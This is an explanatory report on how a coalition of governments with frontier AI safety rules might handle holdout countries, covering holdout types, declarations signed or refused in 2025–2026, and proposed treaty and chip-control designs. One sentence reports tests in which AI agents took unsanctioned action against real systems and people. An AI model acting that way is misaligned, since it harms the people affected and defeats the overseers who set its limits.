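# Handling jurisdictions that refuse to adopt frontier AI safety rules

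## What is a holdout, and why does one refusal matter?

Frontier AI safety rules are requirements that governments place on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They range from requiring developers to publish safety plans to banning them from training larger models. Companies in a handful of countries build nearly all such systems, but people anywhere can use them or be harmed by them, so most proposals would have many governments adopt the same rules. However, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Governments may decline to join, sign and then do nothing, or join and later leave. The governments that keep the rules then have to decide what, if anything, to do about those that don't.

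### Frontier AI, safety rules, coalition and holdout

A system that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI by its danger, as general-purpose models "with capabilities sufficient to pose significant risks to public safety". This definition explains the worry well but is hard for regulators to apply, because nobody knows for sure what a model can do until it exists. Legislators therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The California state law SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

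Rules and proposals vary widely in what they ask of developers above the line. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. These duties don't stop them from building models. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission go further, calling for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with real access, and perhaps an international institution that sets standards and enables verification. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We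 Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments should also slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is among the strictest proposals. It sets out a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and require approval for runs above 10^22. A country that refuses Californian-style rules spares its firms some paperwork and embarrassment, whereas one that refuses the treaty keeps an industry that the members have agreed to freeze.

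The coalition is the group of governments that have adopted a given set of frontier AI safety rules and act together in dealing with those that have not. A holdout is a jurisdiction (a territory with its own rule-making authority, usually a country) that could host frontier AI work but does not adopt or does not enforce the rules. A country with no large data centres and no prospect of getting advanced chips is not a holdout, because its failure to sign endangers nobody.

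### Five kinds of holdout

A country can lack working rules for at least five reasons. These look much the same from outside, but they call for different responses.

Some governments would follow the rules if they could, but evaluating a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and access to the developer, and many ministries have none of these. The call published by the President of the Republic of Finland asks that countries in every region get access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international organisation could monitor firms directly for any state that wants this. Penalising a government in this position makes little sense because it would still lack the means to evaluate models.

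Other governments have capable regulators but reject the rules anyway. They may think the danger is exaggerated, resent standards written abroad, or fear a rival. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, focuses on fear of a rival. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering. If Beijing held its developers back while suspecting American laboratories of secretly continuing, it would have good reason to break the deal, and Washington would be in the same position with the roles reversed. Some supporters of regulation share this fear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

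A third sort of government adopts the rules only on paper. It passes the law and takes the benefits of membership, but never sends an inspector. Outsiders can catch this only by examining what the regulator does, because the law itself will look fine. Vague rules make the pretence very easy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of the G7's Hiroshima Process, under which companies report on model risks voluntarily, so that no country holds back its own industry. It treats this as typical of how rivalry between great powers weakens ambitious proposals. Outsiders can learn very little from a signature on such a pledge about whether the signatory is a holdout.

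Another kind of holdout is a government that uses lax rules to attract AI firms, much as a tax haven attracts deposits. Trager and colleagues warn that states may weaken regulation to give their own firms an edge, and that others may follow. Such a government has no objection to the coalition, because stricter rules elsewhere make its own lax rules more attractive to firms.

Finally, a member may withdraw, keeping the chips and expertise it had as a member. It may do so without any quarrel with the other members. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a 2023 American order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and how that requirement disappeared after a political transition. The order was a domestic rule, but the same elections can decide whether a country keeps a treaty commitment. Treaty drafters expect departures. Finke (2026), in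 *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found that they mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave and set no criteria for ending the treaty as a whole.

Real governments will blur these lines. One that courts foreign laboratories has every reason to plead a shortage of inspectors.

### How one refusal reaches other countries

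A refusal matters most directly because someone could build a dangerous system in the holdout, and borders would do little to contain it. Trager and colleagues note that people worldwide can reach a model over the internet, that thieves can copy it, and that an attacker could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so many more actors can use a system than could have made it. If the developer publishes the trained parameters (an "open-weight" model), anyone with the hardware can run it. Anthropic considers such models potentially riskier than closed ones wherever they come from, but argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its own army and security service. A coalition that watches only for public releases would miss such a model.

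The remaining ways a holdout can cause harm work through the coalition itself. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work, gives the fullest account of them. MIRI writes about holdouts to defend its proposed halt to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability at every cognitive task), but most of its points also apply, with less force, to milder rules.

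Firms in the holdout can charge less because they don't pay for compliance. Their competitors in member states lose business and, MIRI expects, lobby their governments against joining. But Trager and colleagues think firms under strict rules may instead lobby for everyone else to have them too, and note that this motive probably helped bring American industry behind the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. According to Fortune (2026), employees of AI laboratories made a similar request in a July 2026 letter, asking for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Which way firms lobby probably depends on whether they believe the holdouts can be brought in.

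Companies may also move forbidden research to offices abroad, and researchers may leave for better pay. MIRI argues that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a small number of departures would help the holdout disproportionately. This is an inference from the size of the field, not from a count of actual moves. Visas, families and the location of the chips all discourage relocation.

Developers can use computing power in another country more easily than they can move staff there. A developer in the holdout can rent chips in a member's data centre and train a model there without importing any hardware. A member's own firm can also rent machines in the holdout, beyond its regulator's reach. Export controls on physical chips cover neither arrangement, which is why MIRI wants members to gather their chips into monitored facilities and check what remote customers do with them.

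Finally, a holdout can weaken members' will to keep to the agreement. Monitoring a holdout costs money, and the cost falls most heavily on small countries and on the earliest members, who have fewer partners to share it with. Restraint also looks foolish if it only gives someone else the lead. MIRI expects that members who doubt they can stop a forbidden project may abandon the agreement and race. Finke finds a possible legal basis for leaving in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent. Finke thinks a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would be a likely case.

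*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race between two blocs, each of which can cooperate or defect. In that model, an agreement's stability depends on how much the first defector improves its chance of winning. If defecting first gains little, the agreement can survive a good deal of distrust. An agreement is also more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a defector gives up that protection. A holdout too small to threaten an agreement by its size alone can still threaten it if members come to believe that somebody will overtake them.

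### The government's choice as an inequality

A simple inequality captures the decision. A government stays out while

G + C > B + qP

where G is the business it gains by staying out, C the cost of the rules, B the benefits that the coalition reserves for members, P the penalty for staying out and q the chance that the coalition applies the penalty. To see where this comes from, compare two outcomes. A government that joins receives B and pays C, so it ends up with B − C. A government that stays out gains G and expects to lose qP, so it ends up with G − qP. Staying out wins when G − qP is larger than B − C, and moving C and qP across gives the inequality.

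Suppose that G = 4, C = 2, B = 1 and P = 8, in billions of dollars a year. The left side is then 6 and the right side is 1 + 8q. The two sides are equal at q = 5/8, so the government joins only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 62.5%. For example, it stays out if it puts the chance at 50%, because the right side is then 5, and joins at 75%, because the right side is then 7.

In general the threshold is (G + C − B)/P. If the coalition raises B from 1 to 3, the threshold falls to 3/8. With B still at 1, doubling P to 16 lowers it to 5/16. If P is 4, the threshold is 5/4, which no probability can reach, so even a certain penalty would fail. Threatening an enormous penalty may not work either, because severe penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, and a holdout that knows this will lower its estimate of q.

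For an open refusal, q is a judgement about whether the coalition will act, since everyone can see that the government has not joined. When a government adopts the rules only on paper, the coalition must also find out. If it has an 80% chance of noticing and then a 70% chance of acting, q is 0.56. The pretender also enjoys B until someone exposes it. If exposure reduces its payoff by B + P, pretending beats honest membership while G + C > q(B + P). With the same numbers that is 6 > 9q, so the coalition needs q above two thirds to deter a government that is hiding the evidence. Wagman has the same two quantities in mind in proposing to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance becomes the rational course, given that perfect verification is impossible.

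The inequality omits the holdout's own interest in avoiding a catastrophe, which belongs on the side of joining and could outweigh everything else for a government that takes the danger seriously. Finke suggests that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they would otherwise have found expensive or intrusive. The inequality also omits the temptation to rely on other countries' safety efforts without contributing, which belongs on the side of refusing. As the coalition grows, G can rise for the last few holdouts because more firms might want to move somewhere with laxer rules, but the market that the coalition could close to those holdouts grows too. Finally, the inequality does not describe a government that cannot enforce rules at all, for which C is prohibitive until somebody helps to cover it.

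### Changing a decision and limiting a capability

Every measure a coalition can take toward a holdout serves one or both of two aims. The first is to change the holdout's decision by shifting the terms of the inequality until joining looks better, for example by banning imports of the holdout's AI services or offering computing time to members. The second is to limit what the holdout can build, whatever it decides, by withholding chips, forbidding the coalition's own citizens to help, or, at the extreme, sabotage. MIRI relies heavily on the second aim, since many of the problems that outsiders pose "are moot if they simply don't have the chips".

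Whether a measure has worked depends on its aim. A measure meant to change a government's decision has worked if the government adopts the rules and enforces them, while one meant to limit a capability has worked if the holdout trains smaller models, or trains them later, even if its government never concedes anything. Sanctions that fail to get the rules adopted may still have delayed the holdout's models by years.

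They also conflict in design. A penalty persuades a government to comply only if the coalition will lift it afterward. Chip denial protects best when the holdout cannot count on it ending, but a government that expects permanent denial has less reason to comply and more reason to build its own chip supply. MIRI accepts that outsiders could keep improving hardware and algorithms until they needed fewer chips, but thinks a state short of compute would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage that way.

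### The case for leaving a small holdout alone

Pressuring a holdout uses up money and goodwill, so a coalition might reasonably ignore a modest one far behind the frontier. Even MIRI holds that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" if the members control chip production and can see large computing clusters. SB 53 rests on a similar judgement about companies, since the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller ones behind the frontier. But the AGORA text also includes a warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

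How much a holdout matters depends largely on whether the members keep advancing. A holdout that is two years behind and advances at the members' former pace will never catch up if they keep that pace under safety rules. It will catch up in four years if they slow to half speed, and in two if they stop. A holdout that relies on copying the leaders would take longer. Scher and colleagues make a similar estimate for their own proposal: a Chinese company might catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone, and the next actor would likely catch up a couple of years into an American-Chinese halt without global enforcement. Tolerating holdouts is therefore much more workable under rules on testing and transparency than under a halt.

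Distance from the frontier is also a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues stress that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable each year, so a holdout with a fixed stock of chips can reach a dangerous level of capability while still well behind the frontier. A holdout that steals a leading model or downloads an open-weight one doesn't need to train its own.

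A holdout's lag can also shrink quickly. Finke considers a non-member that was far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre would take 12 months, and the fastest build of a frontier facility so far took around four. Finke therefore recommends letting members leave the treaty on four months' notice, assuming they cannot reliably predict or prevent the holdout's chip purchases. If members can count the chips as they arrive, they have longer to decide whether they can still tolerate the holdout.

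## Which governments have stayed outside AI safety rules, and why?

No government has yet refused a binding worldwide set of frontier AI safety rules, because none exists. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still telling the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires its parties to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", which leaves nearly everything to each party. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) complain that agreements of this kind offer aspirations and little clarity about how anyone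 would carry them out. The convention's wording supports that criticism, although McBride and Thierer oppose safety treaties altogether.

So far, governments have mostly been asked to sign declarations, which create no legal duties. Staying out of one changes little by itself, but the record of who has stayed out gives some idea of which governments a coalition would struggle to bring in.

### Signatures and refusals, 2025–2026

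At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, France, China, India and others endorsed a declaration in favour of AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. Information Security Buzz reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The declaration would not have required any American company to test a model. The British refusal was more surprising than the American one because the UK had hosted the first AI Safety Summit fifteen months earlier.

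On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asks for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. The list published by Finland's president has 22 names, from the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Singapore, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories also want UN members to explore an institution that could convene governments whenever a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, so the signatories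 were largely asking for control over other countries' companies.

Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026. Signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and keep the ability to shut their models down. They will also support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them wide discretion. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

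The United States did not sign Macron's Paris Call, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so some American companies have made international promises that their government declined to make. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, and it sets no shared limit on risk.

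| Government | Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | September 2026 Call, at launch | Paris Call, as of 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |

Fifteen of the twenty countries behind the September Call, including Germany and Singapore, were not on the November list, but their absence does not show that they had turned against testing. Both texts remained open to new signatures, and a government may be absent because nobody asked it in time. The American case is clearer, because a cabinet member joined the talks and the government still stayed out. The United States does not avoid AI pacts in general. It holds its own talks with China, and it joined eight partners in a declaration at San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains from China-related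 risks, as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported.

The UK's example shows that a government can quickly reverse a refusal. It declined to sign the vague declaration of 2025 but signed the more specific one of November 2026, under a different prime minister. Andy Burnham had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. The UK has still been careful about its commitments. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed three days after the Paris Call, promises dialogue on "complementary and interoperable" governance but states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

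On 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Governments have no draft to accept or reject yet. If they get one, it will be the first of these texts that its sponsors intend for every country, and governments that refuse it will find it harder to claim that they merely overlooked it.

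### Refusing international rules and having none

A government can stay out of every declaration and still regulate its own developers, as in the United States. California (with SB 53), New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and the federal government has an arrangement for testing leading models before release. In September 2026, President Trump gathered several top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. Most of the binding duties therefore come from the states, which cannot sign a treaty on the country's behalf.

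China also has binding rules at home. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public services could sway opinion or mobilise people. The measures mostly cover what a service may tell the public, so they would not satisfy a coalition worried about bioweapons or loss of control. But they show that Beijing is willing to make developers answer to a regulator before launch.

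The European Union has gone furthest in imposing binding rules on the companies that build AI models. Its AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models as a separate legal category and sets extra requirements for those that carry systemic risk. But Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

These laws do not correspond exactly. SB 53 bases its duties on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and a comparison by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no direct counterpart to either term in the European law. A company could therefore owe a report in California but not in the EU, or the reverse. This creates a practical problem for a coalition. If it counts only signatures, it will classify the United States as having no rules and a country that has signed but has no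 inspectors as a partner. If it compares duties instead, somebody has to decide whether a Californian incident report counts as much as a European one.

### Twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty "AI middle powers" bears on how much law willing governments would bring to a coalition. These jurisdictions, with the EU counted as one, host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use, buy and regulate frontier models. The study uses SB 53's threshold to define a frontier developer. France and Canada narrowly qualify as middle powers because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models but fall below that threshold on estimated compute.

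The researchers read the primary legal texts and recorded each relevant provision separately, as of 30 July 2026. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that no such provision existed.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, which makes them a weaker base for common rules. The rest are in guidance, strategies, codes and drafts. Three quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, so a frontier developer might reasonably dispute whether they apply to it. Only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none of them imposes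 a binding duty on a model developer to have its model evaluated.

That last finding matters most here because the September Call asks for evaluation before release. Several middle powers have set up bodies that can examine models, but almost none of them can act on what they find. The prohibitions have a similar gap because they target what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A government can ban the use of AI to attack a power grid and still have no way to stop a company from releasing a model capable of the attack.

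Governments are still writing AI rules, and not only in rich countries. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. But a coalition of middle powers formed today would have to write most of its binding rules before it could fairly penalise other countries for lacking them.

### Why governments refuse

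Competition is the reason American officials have given most plainly. At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Two weeks earlier, McBride and Thierer had argued at greater length that the United States leads in AI, that this lead is part of its national security, and that other countries would use any American restraint to catch up or overtake it. They expect rivals to sign agreements and then cheat on them, as they say states did with Cold War agreements on dual-use technologies once security or prosperity was at stake.

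The weak point of this argument is the mutual distrust that Wagman describes, because Beijing can reason the same way and each government can then cite the other's absence as proof that it was right. McBride and Thierer would answer that authoritarian states will never be bound anyway, and they mention China's refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. But China did sign the Paris declaration that the United States turned down, so its refusals look selective, perhaps because it judges each text on its terms. The signature is weak evidence too, since that declaration committed its signatories to almost nothing.

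Britain gave only a brief explanation in 2025, citing concerns about national security and "global governance". This is an argument from sovereignty, which McBride and Thierer develop for the United States. They ask who gets to decide what "safe" means when people disagree about it even within one country. They argue that a limit on what a model may do could also limit the answers it may give users, and that foreign governments might then press Americans to give up First Amendment protections. That objection has some force against rules on content, but much less against a duty to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

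Some governments that refuse safety rules doubt the danger. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and that specific interest groups had promoted the early alarm. The evidence has since shifted against this view, at least on whether developers can keep their systems under control. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The problem is therefore no longer hypothetical, though a government can still think that these incidents fall far short of a catastrophe.

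McBride and Thierer raise a related doubt about whether compliance can be checked. They argue that inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons programmes because the components were scarce, bulky or hard to obtain. Checking an AI model might require deep access to its code and data, which they think companies and governments would refuse to give. The developers that signed the Paris Call have moved slightly towards allowing such access by agreeing to support outside evaluators, but they largely decide for themselves what the terms mean.

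Vance also voiced a suspicion in Paris that large, established companies ask for safety rules to shut out smaller competitors. Leading firms do stand to gain from rules that only they can afford to follow, but they hardly behave like a cartel. According to The Brussels Times, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Some of the companies behind the Paris Call are far smaller than Google, which stayed out. A government with this worry could ask for exemptions for small developers instead of rejecting the rules altogether.

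Poorer countries have different complaints, and most have not refused anything. Xinhua reported that at the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted all countries to be free to develop and try out AI systems in the way that suits them. Participants supported keeping frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. To these governments, rules that restrict computing power without providing any in return would look like a way to keep them behind.

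They have also had little part in the drafting. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American and the others were high-income members of the OECD. No states from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the convention's committee as observers in 2025, after the negotiators had adopted the text, so the two countries could decide whether to accept it but could not change it. McBride and Thierer have the opposite complaint, that governments which build no AI want a say over technology that Americans invented and paid for.

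## How would proposed AI agreements treat countries outside them?

Researchers have drafted worldwide agreements on frontier AI, though governments have not, and the drafts differ in how much pressure members would put on other countries. One would bar countries without approved rules from the AI trade. Another would allow sales of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. The strictest would deny outsiders chips, customers and expert help, and would let members destroy a holdout's hardware as a last resort.

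### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. To be certified, a country would have to pass laws that meet the common standard and show that it can enforce them. Assessors would probably look at results too, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it rates countries on eleven outcomes related to money laundering and terrorist financing. A government that adopts the rules but doesn't enforce them should therefore fail, provided the assessors can see what its regulator does.

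Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, in which regulators license frontier models (for example, those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data-centre operators could not supply computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. This rule should stop a developer in a non-member country from renting machines in a member country.

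Certifying countries also protects commercial secrets. International inspectors inside a leading laboratory might learn its methods, and rival governments might use the inspections to spy. If the home regulator inspects the laboratory, less of this information leaves the country, but foreign governments have to trust a regulator's account of its own country's companies.

Members would back the certificate with two trade rules in their own law. The import rule would allow an AI product into a member's market only if its whole supply chain runs through certified countries. The rule would also cover products designed with AI, so a carmaker in a certified country could lose the right to sell a car that its engineers designed with an uncertified model. The export rule would withhold AI chips, models and other inputs from uncertified countries. Members could still refuse sales to certified countries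 for other reasons, such as national security.

In the weaker version of the scheme, the organization asks members to adopt these trade rules. In the stronger version, a country must adopt them to get or keep its certificate. Suppose a member sells $1 billion of AI goods a year to a holdout and $20 billion to other members. If the ban is voluntary, the member can ignore it, keep the $1 billion in sales, and leave other members to punish the holdout. If the ban is a condition of certification, a member that ignores it loses its certificate and puts the $20 billion at risk.

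International punishment usually fails because each government waits for another to take on the burden. The stronger version makes punishment the default, so governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise a change in the rules. Trager and colleagues note that a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of shipping regulation.

The trade ban can also weaken the coalition if a large market leaves. Suppose the departing market buys $15 billion of that $20 billion. The remaining members would have to stop trading with it, so the member in the example would give up $15 billion in sales to protect $5 billion. It would probably rather drop the ban. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that reduces the strong agreement to the weak one, or ends it. They also expect the strong version to need more political will at the start.

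They leave open who would run the organization. It could be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. They suggest reserving some board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, while still giving other countries a say.

### Chips only for inspected countries

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would apply an export rule from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to large shipments of the most advanced AI chips. Article III of the NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

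A country that wanted to import advanced chips in bulk would first regulate frontier AI at home and track the advanced chips it already had. An International AI Agency would then check whether the country met the agency's safeguards. Supplying countries would refuse to sell it chips until it did.

The agency would start with light checks, comparing what companies published with what they had promised to publish and with the findings of independent testers. Later it could monitor data centres remotely. In one method, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. Auditors might eventually visit the largest data centres, but Belfield treats this as a distant goal because the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to settle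 its model inspection agreement.

This agency would examine firms and data centres directly, whereas Trager and colleagues' organization would mostly examine governments. Belfield calls this a difference of degree. A bigger difference for a holdout is that the Secure Chips Agreement restricts only chips and the advanced equipment for making them. It has no import ban, so a holdout that managed to build a good model could still sell access to it in member countries.

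The agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Only a few countries would need to found it, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks the inspection agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. Even so, Belfield argues that the agreement would treat China better than existing American export controls do, because it would offer a way to regain access.

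Belfield also expects a chip agreement to cause resentment. The NPT allows some states to have a dangerous capability and forbids it to others, and a chip agreement would invite complaints about the same kind of division. Large chip importers without an effective regulator, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might object most.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so they treat outsiders much more harshly. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. Members would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility.

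Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily but would struggle to reach the upper one. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper threshold. Members could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

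The draft would also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit on compute alone would soon stop working.

Countries outside the agreement would face a "presumption of denial" when buying AI chips and the machines that make them. They would need authorisation to buy other advanced chips, including phone processors. They could still rent AI chips in member countries, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues say members could end this too. MIRI adds import bans on AI services developed in non-member countries. The draft agreement itself mentions trade restrictions only in general terms, as a step to try before force.

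Members would also be barred from assisting forbidden research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying its tools. Scher and colleagues wrote this ban broadly to cover work that crosses borders, such as a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI interprets the ban as applying to people even when they go abroad, so a researcher who moved to a holdout country to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

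If a country still appeared to be building superintelligence, members would increase the pressure. They would normally begin with trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, though in an emergency they could do this immediately. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a state that did this within the rules.

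The draft defines any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which greatly widens the reach of these measures. A country that had never accepted the limits could therefore face them over a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Members would still have to show that their response was necessary and proportionate.

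The same measures would apply to former members. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They want to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They would also require the ruling council to approve sales of chip-making equipment between members, in case a country joined, built a chip industry and then left.

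That council would initially have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. It could amend the agreement without a vote by anyone else. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in person each training run between the two thresholds.

The same limits could be governed differently. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses the same thresholds but would create a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, all the parties would elect the other ten, and most decisions would need only a majority. Smaller countries would have more reason to accept this version, but the United States and China would have less, because the other members could outvote them on inspections of their own sites.

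| | Jurisdictional certification | Secure Chips Agreement | US–China halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk targeted | Civilian AI that endangers the public, and competition between countries to weaken their rules | Unsafe, insecure or secret frontier training | Superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere |
| Founding members needed | A small group to start; most large markets for full effect | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The United States and China, with the main chip-producing countries |
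| What non-parties lose | Sales of AI products to members; chips and other AI inputs | Bulk purchases of the most advanced chips | Chips, chip-making equipment and expert help; AI sales to members, in MIRI's account; possibly the hardware they already have |
| Who decides | A certifying body of undecided form; members enforce through their own trade law | An inspection agency judges compliance; supplier countries allow or refuse exports | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto |

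### What the designs assume

Jurisdictional certification depends on enough countries having rules worth certifying, and few do at present. If the organization opened today with a standard that required model evaluations, nearly all the middle powers in Schwab and colleagues' study would fail it, and any founders among them would have to ban one another's goods. The founders would therefore need the lead time that Trager and colleagues allow before the trade rules become compulsory. The assessors would also have to decide whether laws in California, New York and Illinois are enough to certify the United States.

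The import rule also assumes that a government can tell which products contain AI from an uncertified country. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they cannot see which model helped design an engine or write a program. An open-weight model from a holdout country can enter as a free download, with no invoice. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The rule would probably work against a company that openly sells an AI service, but much less well against ordinary goods made with AI.

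Their proposal also leaves out military AI, which they expect to be harder to govern. A state that trains a model only for its army has no AI exports to lose, so closing markets would not affect the project. The export rule might still slow the project by blocking chip shipments to that state.

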